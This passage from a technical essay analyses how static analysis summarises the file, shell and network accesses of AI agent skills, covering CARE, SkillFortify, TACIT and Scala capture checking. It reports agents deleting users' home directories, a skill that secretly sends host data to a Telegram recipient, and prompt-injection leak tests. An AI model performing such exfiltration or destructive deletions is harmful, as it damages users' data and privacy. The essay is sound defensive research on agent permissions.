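Calls to other programs are probably much more common. *Beyond Maliciousness* used a language model to read the files of 6,309 skills and found evidence that half of them could run shell commands. The true share could be higher or lower, because a language model's reading is not a sound analysis. If that estimate is roughly right, sound summaries of many of these skills would be ⊤ unless the analyser modelled the commands they run.

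Wildcards hide less, but they can cover exactly the wrong file. Take a script that reads two settings files:

```
load("config/colours.toml")
load("config/fonts.toml")
```

If the analyser can only record how a path begins, it merges two lines that read different files under `config/` into "reads any file under `config/`". Adding a third line that loads `config/credentials.json` doesn't change this summary. The summary is accurate, however, if the script lists the folder and loads whatever it finds there.

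The summaries of Adam and colleagues, which they call synopses, are coarser still. Their entry for the `write_file` tool records that the path argument leads to a file-system write. The same entry covers writes to a test file in the project and to `.bashrc`, which holds commands the shell runs at startup.

Network summaries have a similar problem if they only name hosts:

```
requests.get("https://api.example.com/posts")
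requests.post("https://api.example.com/posts", json=draft)
```

The first line fetches posts and the second publishes one. A summary by host lists only `api.example.com` for both, so it doesn't show that the code publishes anything. Adam and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their prototype, which filters by domain name. For example, a domain filter can't let an agent with sensitive data in its context read social media while preventing it from posting there.

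SkillFortify has the opposite gap. It classifies a GET request as READ and a POST request as WRITE but doesn't record the host, so a POST to the user's own server hides a POST to a stranger's. Recording both the host and the method would be better, though a GET request can also send out a key, for instance as a search term in the URL.

Branches cause trouble when the analyser joins each variable separately:

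```
if preview:
    path, mode = "orders.csv", "r"
else:
    path, mode = "report.txt", "w"
open(path, mode)
```

This script can read the orders or write the report. An analyser that records the two possible paths separately from the two possible modes gets four combinations, one of which empties `orders.csv`. If somebody later edits the script so that it can empty that file, the summary stays the same. Keeping each path together with its mode avoids this but takes more memory. An analyser loses precision in the same way on the `save` function discussed earlier if it ignores the calling context and merges all calls to the function.

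### Statement order and the deleted home directory

To save time, some analyses ignore the order of statements and assume that a variable may hold any value that any statement gives it. The August 2026 case in which Claude deleted Sebastien Guillemot's home directory shows the harm this can cause.

The following script is not Claude's code but a schematic reconstruction, based on the account in Tom's Hardware of a test and a cleanup that shared a variable name:

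```
target = tempfile.mkdtemp()
target = HOME
assert is_dangerous(target)
shutil.rmtree(target)
```

The first line creates a temporary folder and stores its path. The second replaces that path with the home directory, and the third confirms that the safeguard recognises the home directory as dangerous. It does, so the script continues, and the cleanup on the last line deletes the home directory. A correct version needs only a different order:

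```
target = HOME
assert is_dangerous(target)
target = tempfile.mkdtemp()
shutil.rmtree(target)
```

Both scripts consist of the same four statements, so an analysis that ignores their order must summarize both as "creates a temporary folder, and deletes that folder or the home directory".

The summary lists the fatal deletion, but it lists the same deletion for the correct script, where it is a false alarm. A reviewer would also expect the home directory to appear in a test of whether a tool refuses to delete it. After a few such false alarms, most reviewers would probably stop looking. The deletion is hidden in the sense of the definition, because moving one line removes it from the program without changing the summary.

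An analyser that follows the order of the statements avoids this problem, because `target` has only one possible value on the last line. A second variable name would also work. If the script stores the temporary folder in `scratch` and deletes `scratch`, even an analysis that ignores order can report that nothing else gets deleted. Many compilers rename variables this way internally before analysing a program.

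Guillemot's *Bad news* (2026) gives a somewhat different account. Claude Opus 4.8 had noticed that a symbolic link in `/tmp` could lead a cleanup script to delete data elsewhere, so it wrote a "safe" deletion script meant to work only inside `/tmp`. It tested the script by trying to delete the home directory. The script should have blocked the deletion but didn't. Guillemot doesn't mention a shared variable, and neither does Dagens PS's *AI-assistenten skulle städa datorn*, which retells his posts.

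On this account the safeguard itself was broken, and following the order of statements would not have been enough. The analyser would have had to prove that the safeguard stops a call that targets the home directory. An analyser that can't prove this has to report "may delete the home directory" whether or not the safeguard works.

Some Codex users had lost files in a related way. In July, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports in which GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted files. Most commonly, Codex was running with full access and no sandbox, and the model tried to point the variable `HOME` at a temporary directory but deleted the real home directory by mistake. The quoted explanation doesn't include the exact mechanism, but the assignment and the deletion may have run in separate shells, so the second shell still had the original value. If so, an analyser that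 looked at one command at a time would find the same `rm -rf "$HOME"` in the harmless case and the disastrous one.

### Is it harmless to declare too much?

A skill's declaration, like a computed summary, can be too broad. Metere requires a skill's capabilities to stay within the declared set but does not object to declaring extra ones. He calls over-declaration "loud, contained", and an operator can find it later by comparing the declaration with the log.

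If a skill declares that it may delete files and never does, the user could still have read beforehand about everything it did. Under-declaring is more dangerous and, at present, more common. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable header declared any tools, and 457 of those declared less than their files could do.

That could change if harnesses start to enforce declarations. The same study notes that developers of Android apps, browser extensions and Alexa skills mostly asked for more permissions than they needed. It attributes the difference to enforcement, since those platforms blocked whatever a developer had not requested, while a skill's declaration blocks nothing. Metere's system would block undeclared capabilities, which would give skill authors the same incentive to ask for too much, because a missing entry would break the skill and an unnecessary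 one does them no harm.

A declaration doesn't show the reviewer which accesses are needed and which aren't. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) describes a real skill called `deep-work`, which tracks work sessions and charts them. When a user asks for the chart of the last seven days, the skill also instructs the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram recipient and to collect host identifiers, network settings and command history for sending. A declaration of "reads files, uses the network" would cover all of this and would look reasonable for a skill that might sync its records.

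Wu and colleagues test whether an action is needed by removing or neutralising it and running the task again. The action was unnecessary if the core steps and required side effects remain and the result still meets the user's goal. They call an action over-privileged if it is unnecessary or the request did not authorise it. The same action can be fine for one request and over-privileged for another, so no declaration fixed at installation can match every task. Their tool confirmed over-privileged actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or about one in ten. These figures describe skills' actions rather than their declarations, but they suggest that a broad declaration will quite often cover something the user doesn't need.

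Comparing a skill's declaration with a log helps less than Metere suggests, because a single run uses so little of what the skill can do. In the sandbox runs for *Beyond Maliciousness*, about one skill in twelve used a shell, although half appeared able to. A comparison after one session would list many needed capabilities as unused, and it would come too late to prevent the skill from leaking a key.

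In Metere's own system, the harness no longer prompts for confirmation of declared calls once a skill has passed the checks, so an unneeded "delete files" entry removes a prompt that might have stopped a mistake. An attacker who controls the model through text it reads can use every declared capability but no others. Metere's upper bound on what such a model can leak in one tool call is log₂(|D| + 1) bits for |D| declared capabilities, which rises from 2 bits with three capabilities to 3 bits with seven.

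Metere is right that declaring too much can't break containment, but it is harmless only if the declaration gives the skill nothing. In his system, a declaration gives the skill permission to act without asking. *SkillGuard* (2026) is stricter. A declared permission must still be granted at run time, and the system refuses behaviour that doesn't fit the expected context.

### Remedies and their costs

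An analyser can hide fewer accesses by using finer descriptions. It can keep exact paths until there are, say, fifty and only then switch to a pattern, and it can record the method and full address of each network request. This makes the analysis slower and the summary longer, and a reviewer may not read a long list.

Finer descriptions also can't supply information that isn't in the program, such as the path for `write_file`, which arrives only when the agent calls the tool. Adam and colleagues ask the tool's developer to wrap such writes in a small sandbox, and their analyser puts wrapped writes in a separate category. The synopsis then distinguishes writes that the sandbox will check from unchecked writes, but the developer has to change the code.

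Listing sensitive resources separately is a more targeted remedy. Let K be a list of sensitive accesses, such as reading each private key, and let α₀ be the original summary function. The new summary has two parts:

α(A) = (α₀(A), A ∩ K)

The second part lists the accesses in K that the program can perform. Removing any of them from A changes that part, so α can no longer hide an access in K. The two scripts at the start of this section now get different summaries.

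*Beyond Maliciousness* reports that about 35% of the skills appeared able to read files, but only 13% could reach credentials, and 397 skills (6%) combined credentials with network access. Distinguishing credential access from other file reads can therefore narrow a reviewer's search. Skill authors currently can't declare credential access because the header has no term for it.

Someone has to write the list of sensitive files, though, and it will never be complete. A list of common key files won't include a company's confidential price sheet. And when an analyser can determine only that a script reads "any path", it has to mark every file on the list as possibly read. Such a script then triggers every warning, even if it only opens a text file that the user names.

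An analyser can also report where it lost precision. For the four-line script, the report might be "⊤ from line 4: no model of `git`". The reviewer then knows which line to examine, and the agent may be able to replace that line. Finding the source takes little extra work when one call caused the loss, but sometimes the loss builds up over many joins and no single line is responsible. The analyser can also use this information to make a quick, coarse pass first and then repeat the analysis more precisely only where the loss affected the result. The second pass takes time, and it doesn't help when the analyser has no model of Git.

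A different kind of remedy is to add an *under-approximation*, a set that contains only accesses the program really can perform. One useful choice is the set M(p) of accesses that occur in every run that finishes normally. Together with the over-approximation Ê(p), it encloses the exact set E(p) from both sides:

M(p) ⊆ E(p) ⊆ Ê(p)

For the faulty test script, an analyser that follows statement order could put the deletion of the home directory in M(p). A warning that the script "will delete the home directory" is much harder to ignore than one that it "may delete the home directory", which a reviewer might dismiss as a false alarm.

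Computing M(p) takes a second analysis, which keeps only the accesses that occur on both sides of a branch, so anything inside an `if` without an `else` drops out. An attacker can exploit this by putting code that steals a key behind a condition that is nearly always true. The access then stays in the "may" part of the summary with all the false alarms, so this remedy is better at catching accidental accesses than deliberately hidden ones.

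### Measurements of precision

Published figures on the precision of path analysis seem scarce. Christensen and colleagues report that their string analysis gave results of "useful precision" in benchmarks, but they used it for checks such as finding syntax errors in SQL, not for listing files. The clearest figures are for other kinds of data and may not apply to paths.

*Structural Analysis* (2012) studied how programs arrange objects in memory. It compared an analyser with a hypothetical one that used the same descriptions but correctly predicted the effect of every operation. The real analyser generally got 80% to 90% of the properties right. This method separates the analyser's mistakes from the limits of the descriptions, and the paper notes that a high score would mean little if the descriptions were too coarse. If the only available description were "reads files under the home directory",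 an analyser could score 100% on the two scripts at the start of this section and still hide the key.

*Evaluating Design Tradeoffs in Numeric Static Analysis for Java* (2018) measured how design choices affect the number of array accesses that an analyser can prove to be within bounds. In the study's statistical model, analysing functions before their callers, instead of starting from the callers, reduced this number by about 130. Distinguishing between different calls to the same function made no significant difference. This is surprising given the `save` example, but array bounds may depend less on the caller than file paths do.

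Comparing two summaries also requires a way to tell how much worse one is than the other. *Easing Maintenance of Academic Static Analyzers* (2024) points out that going from "x < 1" to "x ≤ 1" loses less than going from "x ≤ 1" to ⊤, although both steps replace a description with a larger one. *Analyzing the Analyzers* (2026) measures such differences by model counting, which counts the values that satisfy a logical formula. It applies this method to four families of descriptions and compares their precision with what programs actually do.

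The same idea could work for paths. If a program can write two files and its summary covers 26, the program can write only one in 13 of the covered files. But a plain count gives every file the same weight. In a home directory with 100,000 files, a summary that covers one extra file would look almost perfect, whether that file was a cached icon or the user's private key.

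## Accesses that static analysis leaves out

Suppose a script draws a chart with a small plotting library, and an analyser summarises the script as "writes `build/chart.png`". The library also sends a usage count to its developers' server each time it loads. The summary leaves this out, so even a reviewer who forbids all network traffic would approve the script. The transmission is an *omitted access*, meaning one that the program can perform but the summary doesn't cover. In the earlier notation, it belongs to E(p) but not to Ê(p).

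A broad entry in the summary can hide a specific access, but a cautious reviewer can still block that access by refusing the entry. For example, refusing "reads files under the home directory" also stops the script from reading the SSH key. A reviewer can't block an omitted access this way, because the summary has no entry for it.

Auditors also detect the two faults differently. If a single run performs an access that the summary doesn't cover, that run proves the summary wrong. A run can't prove a summary wrong for hiding an access, because a summary that hides an access is still correct. Removing an access and repeating the analysis doesn't distinguish the faults, since the summary stays the same either way. One summary can have both faults, for example if it raises a dozen false alarms about the disk and omits all network accesses.

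### Code the analyser can't read

Most omissions come from code that the analyser never read or could not interpret. Programs with plug-ins often contain something like this:

```
name = settings["exporter"]
exporter = importlib.import_module(name)
exporter.save(report)
```

The second line is a *dynamic import*, which loads the module named in the settings. This is a form of *reflection*, in which a program looks up functions, classes or modules by name while it runs. If the analyser knows the setting is `pdf_export`, it can read that module. Otherwise it could join the summaries of all the modules installed on the machine, but some will start processes or delete files, so the result would be close to ⊤.

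The tempting alternative is to assume that the call does nothing. An analyser faces the same choice in several other places:

| What the analyser meets | Cautious answer | What the summary omits if the analyser assumes no access |
|---|---|---|
| Code that the program assembles as text and then runs | ⊤ | Everything the assembled code does |
| A dynamic import or other reflection | ⊤, or the join over everything the name could refer to | Everything the loaded code does |
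| A native extension (compiled code, often written in C) | ⊤ for each function without a rule | Files and connections that the compiled code opens |
| An installed dependency | The summary of its source code, or ⊤ if the source is missing | Caches, downloads and usage reports |
| A build or installation script | ⊤, unless the analyser can read the script | Whatever the package's developers do during installation |
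| Another process | ⊤, unless the analyser has a model of the program | All delegated accesses |
| A setting that the program reads at run time | The join over all possible values | Accesses under any value except the expected one |

Adam and colleagues rely on people to label library functions for their analyser by what the functions do, such as "writes a file" or "makes a network request". System calls, which operate below the level of ordinary library functions, are harder to label because the same `write` call can go to a file, a network connection or another process. As a precaution, they want the analyser to reject any tool that makes system calls directly, or to record an overly broad effect for it.

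Dependencies often come with source code, so the main obstacle to analysing them is their size. But an agent's script may install a package and then import it. Before the run, the package isn't on the disk, so the analyser can't read it. The analyser could download the package separately, provided that the script specifies the exact version.

An analyser can misidentify even a familiar import. The analysis of the four-line script was based on the assumption that its imports load Python's own modules. If the script's folder contains a file called `json.py`, Python normally loads that file instead of its own `json` module.

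Some consequences fall outside the definition of an access. When an agent saves a source file, a development server that watches the folder may restart and run the new code. The agent's program didn't start the server, so a complete summary of the program would contain only the write, though the user would probably also want to know about the restart and the code it runs.

### Why practical tools assume nothing happens

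Many developers of analysis tools knowingly let their tools miss some of the behaviour that the hardest language features can produce. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a manifesto by Livshits, Vardoulakis and colleagues (2015), says that this unsoundness is ubiquitous in practical whole-program analysers presented as precise and scalable, and that most researchers outside a small group of experts are unaware of it. It calls such tools *soundy*, meaning that they cover all possible behaviour for most of a language but make exceptions for a few features they can't handle well, such as reflection.

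The main reason is that ⊤ spreads. If the analyser can't determine what a piece of assembled code does, it has to treat every variable as possibly changed, and every later description that depends on those variables becomes useless too. In his lecture slides, Smaragdakis, who co-wrote the manifesto, discusses a Java call that loads a class by name and says that returning all possible classes is too imprecise. He also warns that best-effort handling of complex features takes too much work, much of it wasted, with more than half of the program non-analysable.

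This trade-off is sensible for a tool that looks for bugs, because hundreds of false alarms may lead the developer to abandon it. In a permission check, a missed access is more serious, because whoever reads the summary takes a missing entry to mean that the access can't happen. Metere's claim that existing dataflow analysers already produce the set of a script's accesses therefore needs a further qualification, because if those analysers are soundy, as we'd expect from the manifesto, their output may omit accesses that the script can perform.

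Always returning ⊤ would also be a poor solution. Adam and colleagues tested their static analysis without its sandboxes in three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful variant. It blocked all three harmful variants, but also file writes that the user wanted, because it couldn't show that they would stay within the permitted paths. Three scenarios are too few to estimate how often this would happen, but users who face such refusals daily will look for a way to turn the check off.

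An analyser can avoid some of this by listing what it did not analyse, just as it could name Git as the source of the ⊤ in the four-line script. For the plotting script, it could print "writes `build/chart.png`; not analysed: the plotting library, loaded in line 1". The permission check can then treat the library as ⊤, ask the user, or run the script in a sandbox without network access.

Smaragdakis also describes *empirical soundness*, where researchers measure how much an analyser misses in real programs and try to bring that close to zero by covering the common uses of dynamic features. This works best when future code resembles the code in the test. It gives less assurance if an agent has been following instructions from a malicious web page, because an attacker has good reason to use unusual code.

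### The shell as a boundary

Much of what an agent does goes through the shell, where nearly all of these problems occur at once. *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, by Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, describes the effects of shell programs as often irreversible and hard to predict. It attributes this to the shell's execution model, its reliance on outside programs and state, its dynamic expansion of text, and the interactions among these.

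Expansion means that the shell rewrites a line before it starts any program. It replaces variables with their values and replaces a command inside `$(...)` with that command's output. It then splits the result into words and replaces patterns such as `*.log` with the names of matching files, a step known as *globbing*. The program receives only the finished words. Here is a short invented example:

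```
cd "$WORKDIR"
rm -f *.log $EXTRA
```

The obvious summary, "deletes the `.log` files in `$WORKDIR` and the file named in `$EXTRA`", omits other files the script could delete. If the `$WORKDIR` folder doesn't exist, `cd` prints an error, but by default the script continues in the folder where it started, and `rm` deletes the `.log` files there. `$EXTRA` is unquoted, so the shell splits its value at the spaces and expands any patterns. If the value is `old *`, the command targets `old` and nearly every other file in the folder.

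Without the value of `$EXTRA`, a sound analyser has to report that the script may delete anything the account can delete. Adding `|| exit 1` to the first line ends the script when `cd` fails. Like the `isalnum` check, this small change lets the analyser rule out a class of accesses.

Variables and command substitutions also hamper tools that speed up scripts by running parts of them in parallel. In *Practically Correct, Just-in-Time Shell Script Parallelization*, Kallas, Mustafa and colleagues explain that handling them often requires knowing the current state of the shell and the file system. Their system therefore alternates between evaluating the script and parallelising it. An access analyser could similarly wait until just before `rm` starts, when the working directory, the variables and the matching files are known. But the earlier lines have already run by then, and in a longer script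 one of them might have deleted something before the analyser reached the line that the user would have refused.

A fully expanded line still doesn't show what the program does with its arguments. The command `cp report.txt out` creates or overwrites a file called `out`, unless `out` is a folder, in which case it writes `out/report.txt`. An analyser needs a rule like this for every command and every option that changes which files the command touches.

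*Caruca* (2025) contrasts ShellCheck, which looks for known mistakes in a script's text, with Shseer, which works through the script symbolically and tracks its effects on the shell and the file system. Shseer therefore needs a complete specification of what each command requires of the file system and what it changes. Caruca derives these specifications automatically by running the command, tracing its system calls and comparing the file system before and after. Any effect that none of the trial runs triggers will be missing from the specification and from every summary that relies on it.

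*NaSh* (2025), a design for a shell that takes instructions in ordinary language, similarly treats the code that combines commands as fully analysable, but not the parts of a script that rely on external commands. When a command has no annotations, *NaSh* falls back on testing it with random inputs and environments. Such testing may find bugs, but it can't establish that a command never touches a given file.

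Analysing whole shell scripts before they run is fairly new. Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025) argued for it in *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again*, pointing out that even very careful shell developers discover devastating bugs only at run time. Adam and colleagues' analysis becomes conservative wherever a tool calls the shell, a database or a web service. They expect that a companion analysis for shell commands would reduce their reliance on sandboxes.

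### CARE: a verdict on one command

A simpler approach is to judge each command as safe or harmful just before it runs. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that does this for AI agents' shell commands. The checker first rewrites the command into a standard form and parses it, without executing anything. It then computes four scores, for the command's structure, the kind of program it calls, the paths it names and its resemblance to 139 known risky patterns. The path score distinguishes reading from writing, so displaying a system file counts for much less than appending to one.

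CARE adds the scores with fixed weights. It allows the command if the total is below 0.15 and denies it if the total is 0.35 or higher. In between, it denies commands with strong evidence against them and sends the rest to a language model.

Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 549 commands, 220 dangerous and 329 safe. It stopped 75.91% of the dangerous commands and wrongly blocked three (0.91%) of the safe ones. The average check took 2.32 milliseconds, and CARE sent only 23 commands to the language model. They calculate that if one command in a hundred were dangerous, CARE would miss about 24 dangerous commands and block about 90 safe ones out of every 10,000 commands.

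A harder test of CARE used 600 commands that a model had written in response to requests for attacks. Without a guard, 74.83% of the commands executed successfully in the test sandbox. CARE reduced this to 52.50%, and to 37.33% when its own language model was removed, because that model had let through some commands that the fixed rules would have blocked.

These results are useful for screening, but a permission check has to compare the code's accesses with a grant, and an "allow" verdict doesn't list any accesses. Deleting the `build` folder is right if the user asked for a clean rebuild, but wrong if the folder holds the only copy of a release. CARE doesn't have access to the user's request, so it can't distinguish these cases.

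Verdicts also can't be combined the way summaries can. The union of two sound summaries covers both commands, but two commands that are each harmless alone may do damage when run in sequence. Liu and colleagues leave such sequences out of scope.

CARE uses a command's text and some information about the file system, such as where links lead, but it doesn't read the scripts that the command runs. Its fixed rules therefore give `python3 setup.py` the same scores before and after an agent rewrites `setup.py`. CARE missed 24% of the dangerous commands in the test data, but this figure doesn't measure how many accesses it omitted, because the data label commands as dangerous or safe and don't list what they access.

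### What SkillFortify's theorem covers

SkillFortify infers levels of access from text patterns and produces a summary. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* claims that the tool's analysis is sound. According to its theorem, if the tool reports no violation, no access in any run exceeds the declared level. It is unclear whether this guarantee covers an access that matches no pattern.

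The proof guarantees nothing about accesses that match no rule's pattern. It requires the inferred levels to cover everything the skill does, and relies for this on a lemma about the individual rules, but the lemma applies only to program states that match a rule's pattern. If an access matches no pattern, no rule applies and the level stays at NONE, which implicitly assumes that nothing happens.

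The paper acknowledges this by describing the software as sound only with respect to "the operations it extracts". Those operations don't include a command that a script assembles while running, or a web address that it reads from a file. The paper treats such cases as outside the theorem rather than as counterexamples to it. That is consistent, but it makes the guarantee much narrower. Users want to know that a skill can't exceed its declaration, but the theorem shows only that the operations the parser found don't exceed it, so a skill passes if the parser finds nothing.

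Static analysis can miss accesses that a skill delegates to another program, even when the parser works as intended. A skill that runs `make report` gets the level WRITE for the shell, but under the published rules its file-system level stays at NONE unless something else in the skill matches a file rule. A skill that declares only shell access would then pass, although `make` may write hundreds of files. The separate entries for files and network would mean little if "shell: WRITE" were read as permission for anything a shell can do.

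The paper's benchmark doesn't show how often the analysis misses accesses. It counted a malicious skill as detected after one sufficiently serious finding, even if the summary left out everything else the skill could access. SkillFortify flagged 250 of 270 malicious skills and none of the 270 benign ones, which the benchmark's generator had built without malicious behaviour. Twelve of the 20 misses involved deceptive or clashing names, which nobody can detect from a skill's contents alone.

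### Documented commands and executed commands

These tools all analyse something that might run, but for many skills, much of what a scanner reads is documentation, with example commands that an agent may or may not follow. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) measured how closely the documented commands match the ones an agent issues.

They sampled 40 skills from ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw skills, and had Claude Sonnet 5 follow each skill's documentation in a disposable container. A fixed set of rules sorted the documented code blocks and the agent's commands into 33 classes by their consequences, such as credential access or running code from the network. One skill dropped out because its output crashed the harness. The other 39 produced 144 commands:

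- 2 commands (1.4%) appeared verbatim in the documentation.
- 92 (63.9%) were recomposed, meaning that the wording was new but the class occurred in the documentation.
- 50 (34.7%) were unanticipated, because their class occurred in none of the documented code blocks.

The paper also reports an earlier run, made with a harness that its authors did not keep. That run had 93 commands from 40 skills, with shares of 3.2%, 60.2% and 36.6%. The two runs are separate measurements with similar results, and readers can check only the later one against published records.

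The agent typically made small changes, such as adding a version check before an installation, redirecting output or splitting one documented step into three. These changes can still matter for an access summary, since redirecting output to a file adds a write that is not in the documentation.

The 34.7% figure is the share of commands with an unanticipated class. The share of accesses that a summary of the documentation would omit could be higher or lower. All 50 unanticipated commands fell into the general class for shell commands that match no specific rule, and they came from only 14 skills. Taneja and Weber found no case in which the agent's rewording produced a more severe class than the documentation contained. The rules also give each code block only its most severe class, so a block with an installation and some routine commands may count only as an installation. Some "unanticipated"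 commands may therefore resemble routine ones in the documentation. However, a recomposed command can also have the expected class and touch a different file.

The study was also narrow. It sampled only skills that all the registry's checks had rated clean and whose documentation contained at least one command of a specific class, and it used only one agent.

Documentation also lists actions that the agent never attempts. In a related test, Taneja and Weber chose skills that document an action their system never lets an agent perform unsupervised, such as running an installer straight from the network. The agent attempted such an action for 23 of the 53 skills that produced any commands. A summary of the documentation can therefore include accesses that the agent never attempts and omit some that it performs.

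Tool descriptions have the same weakness. Adam and colleagues give the example of a tool described as writing content to a file. Its code also sends the tool's name and the size of the content to a metrics service, which could leak private data when someone is working on a closed-source project. An analyser can find this transmission in the code but not in the description.

The input to the analysis therefore has to be the code about to run. For a script that comes with a skill, this means the script and its installed dependencies, and much of the analysis can happen in advance. A command that the agent composes doesn't exist until it is issued, so the harness has to analyse the exact string it is about to pass to the shell, along with any script the string names. CARE's fixed rules take about a third of a millisecond per command, but analysing a script and its dependencies will take longer.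 The harness can save time by storing summaries of the dependencies and reusing them until the files change.

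## Languages that record accesses in types

Any line of a Python or shell script can open a file or start a program, so an analyser has to allow for an access anywhere. A language can make this easier with two rules: code may access a resource only through a value it was given, and each function's type lists which of these values the function may use. If the compiler enforces both rules, the types serve as an access summary. When the compiler can't confirm that code stays within its declared type, it rejects the code instead of returning ⊤, and the agent has to write something clearer.

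### Effects and capabilities

The rule about types comes from *effect systems*. An ordinary type describes the value that an expression produces, such as an integer or a string. *Types and Effects* (Lucassen, 1987) proposed languages in which every expression also has an effect, a description of what it may do to each region of memory. *Polymorphic Effect Systems* (Lucassen and Gifford, 1988) continued this work. "Polymorphic" refers to functions whose effect depends on their arguments. For example, a function that applies an operation to every item in a list deletes files only if the operation does. The effect system represents such a function's effect with a variable and fills in the variable at each call.

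The rule about values comes from *object capabilities*. An object capability is a value, such as a file handle or a network connection, that lets its holder use a resource. Code can't construct one from a string, so it has to receive it from other code. Object capabilities differ from the capabilities that Metere's skills declare, which are names on a list. Languages such as E and Joe-E use object capabilities but enforce them only at run time, so a function's type doesn't show which ones the function holds.

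### Capture checking in Scala 3

*Capture checking*, an experimental feature of the Scala 3 compiler, combines the two ideas. A function that writes a string to a file through the capability `f` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, meaning it takes a string, returns no useful value and may use `f`. The part in braces is the *capture set*. A function of type `String -> Unit` has an empty capture set and is *pure*, so it can't write to a file, send data or print. The thick arrow in `String => Unit` allows any capability, much like ⊤.

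In an example from *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (Pham, Bračevac and colleagues, 2026), a function accepts only tasks of type `() ->{net} Unit`. A caller passes it a task that reads a secret file and sends the contents over the network. The compiler rejects the call because the task also uses the file-system capability `fs`, which is not in the set `{net}`.

The compiler can check each function against the declared types of the functions it calls, without rechecking their bodies. This keeps the check fairly fast. *What's in the Box* (Xu, Bračevac and colleagues, 2025) reports that capture checking took less than 15% of the total time to compile Scala's standard library.

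A capture set is still an over-approximation. If a function writes to `f` only when the user asks for verbose output, its set contains `f` even if the user never asks. A set can also refer to a resource indirectly. In an example from *Scoped Capabilities for Polymorphic Effects* (2022), a logger holds a file-system capability, and a list that computes its items on demand uses the logger. The list's type names only the logger, so a reader has to look up the logger's type to find the file system.

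Capture sets identify individual capabilities, so permitting or forbidding a whole category is awkward. Pham and colleagues therefore tag capabilities and arrange the tags in a tree. A type can then allow any capability except those under the tag `ThreadLocal`, or restrict parallel code to capabilities that only read.

### TACIT and the file system

Odersky, who designed Scala, and his colleagues at EPFL applied capture checking to agents in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Their server, TACIT, gives an agent a tool for running Scala code. It compiles each snippet and runs it only if it compiles successfully. The snippet can reach files, other programs and the network only through a small library that provides capabilities.

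Ordinary Scala would let an agent get around this. A type cast, for example, can give a value a type that no longer mentions the capabilities it holds. TACIT therefore compiles the agent's code in *safe mode*. As Scala's *Safe Mode* explains, this mode forbids:

- casts and pattern matches that the compiler can't check
- a module of deliberately unsafe features
- annotations that switch off checks
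- reflection, which also causes omissions in ordinary static analysis
- global objects that are not themselves safe.

It also switches on capture checking, including for changes to data in memory.

The script from earlier that saves a report could look roughly like this in TACIT:

```
requestFileSystem("/home/ana/project") {
  val name = access("/home/ana/project/name.txt").read().trim
  access(s"/home/ana/project/build/$name.txt").write(report)
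}
```

The first line requests a file-system capability with a root directory. The library creates the capability, passes it to the block in braces and invalidates it when the block ends. The function `access` requires this capability, so code that calls it outside such a block doesn't compile. The block can't return the capability, because the type of its result can't refer to a value that exists only inside the block. In one benchmark program, an agent tried to return a list of file handles, and the compiler rejected the code.

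The types don't show which files the block touches. The root is an ordinary string, and the library compares each path with it only at run time. If `name.txt` contains `../../todo`, the second path leads out of the project and the library should stop the write with an error. If it contains `../notes`, the path leads out of `build` but stays in the project, so the write goes ahead. Handling the mirror folder's junctions would also depend on the run-time check, specifically on whether the library resolves links before it compares paths.

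| Question about the snippet | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|
| Does it use the file system? | The types, before the run |
| Can it keep the capability after the block ends? | The types, before the run |
| Which root does it ask for? | The text, if the root is a constant |
| Is each path under that root? | The library, during the run |
| Does it read, write or delete? | The method calls in the text, since the capture set is the same for all three |
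| Does it contact only the hosts it listed? | The library, during the run |

A function that reads one file through `fs` and a function that deletes all the project's files through `fs` both have the capture set `{fs}`. The capture set therefore may not distinguish one access from another, and the summary "reads files under the home directory" has the same problem. In the paper's examples, the agent's own code also chooses the root. To confine the agent to one folder, a user needs the library to limit which roots the code can choose.

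A library's designer can make the types more informative by providing narrower capabilities. In another of the paper's examples, an agent compares confidential contracts and gets two values, `docs` for the document database and `out` for the summary file. A function that captures only `out` can access only that file. This works well when the user knows in advance which resources the task needs, but an agent that has to find a bug somewhere in a large project needs a broader capability.

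### The wrapper for confidential data

A list of accesses can't show whether data from one access ends up in another. For example, a script may need to read a key and contact a server, and the list looks the same whether or not the script sends the key to that server. TACIT addresses this with a wrapper type called `Classified`.

When a snippet reads a file from a folder the user has marked confidential, it gets the text inside this wrapper. The wrapper's `map` method applies a function to the text and wraps the result again, but it accepts only pure functions. The agent can write `key.map(_.trim)` to remove surrounding spaces, but `key.map(k => println(k))` doesn't compile because printing needs a capability. If the agent prints the wrapper itself, it sees only `Classified(****)`, while the user sees the real text in a separate output. For tasks such as summarising, a snippet can pass the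 wrapped text to a second language model that the user trusts, and the answer also comes back wrapped.

### Leaks, completed tasks and retries

Odersky and colleagues tested the wrapper on a sample project with a folder of API keys and other secrets. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in the material the agent reads) and added 11 requests in which the user asks for the secrets outright or under a pretext. They ran the resulting 131 trials twice for each model, once with the wrapper and once with the secrets as plain text. A trial counted as leak-free if no secret appeared in the agent's output.

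With the typed wrapper, neither model leaked secrets in any trial. Without it, 98.5% of trials were leak-free for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 91.6% for MiniMax M2.5. Most of the leaks came from the 11 direct requests, eight of which led MiniMax to leak secrets and two of which led Sonnet to do so. Only three of the 240 injection trials caused a leak.

The researchers built this test themselves to check the exact property that their types are meant to guarantee. We should expect a perfect score if the compiler and library work correctly, so the result mostly confirms that they do. It is little evidence that the compiler would withstand determined attempts to find a flaw. The basic type system has computer-checked proofs, but the paper does not prove that safe mode as a whole delivers its guarantees.

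They also ran AgentDojo, an existing set of prompt-injection tests, on TACIT with two models. One of nearly 2,000 injections counted as successful, because the agent quoted a review recommending the attacker's hotel, although it booked the right one. The paper describes TACIT's task completion rate as comparable to that of CaMeL, an earlier defence, but the figures vary a lot. With the model o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.86% of the office tasks and CaMeL 81.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64.29% of the travel tasks and CaMeL 1.4%.

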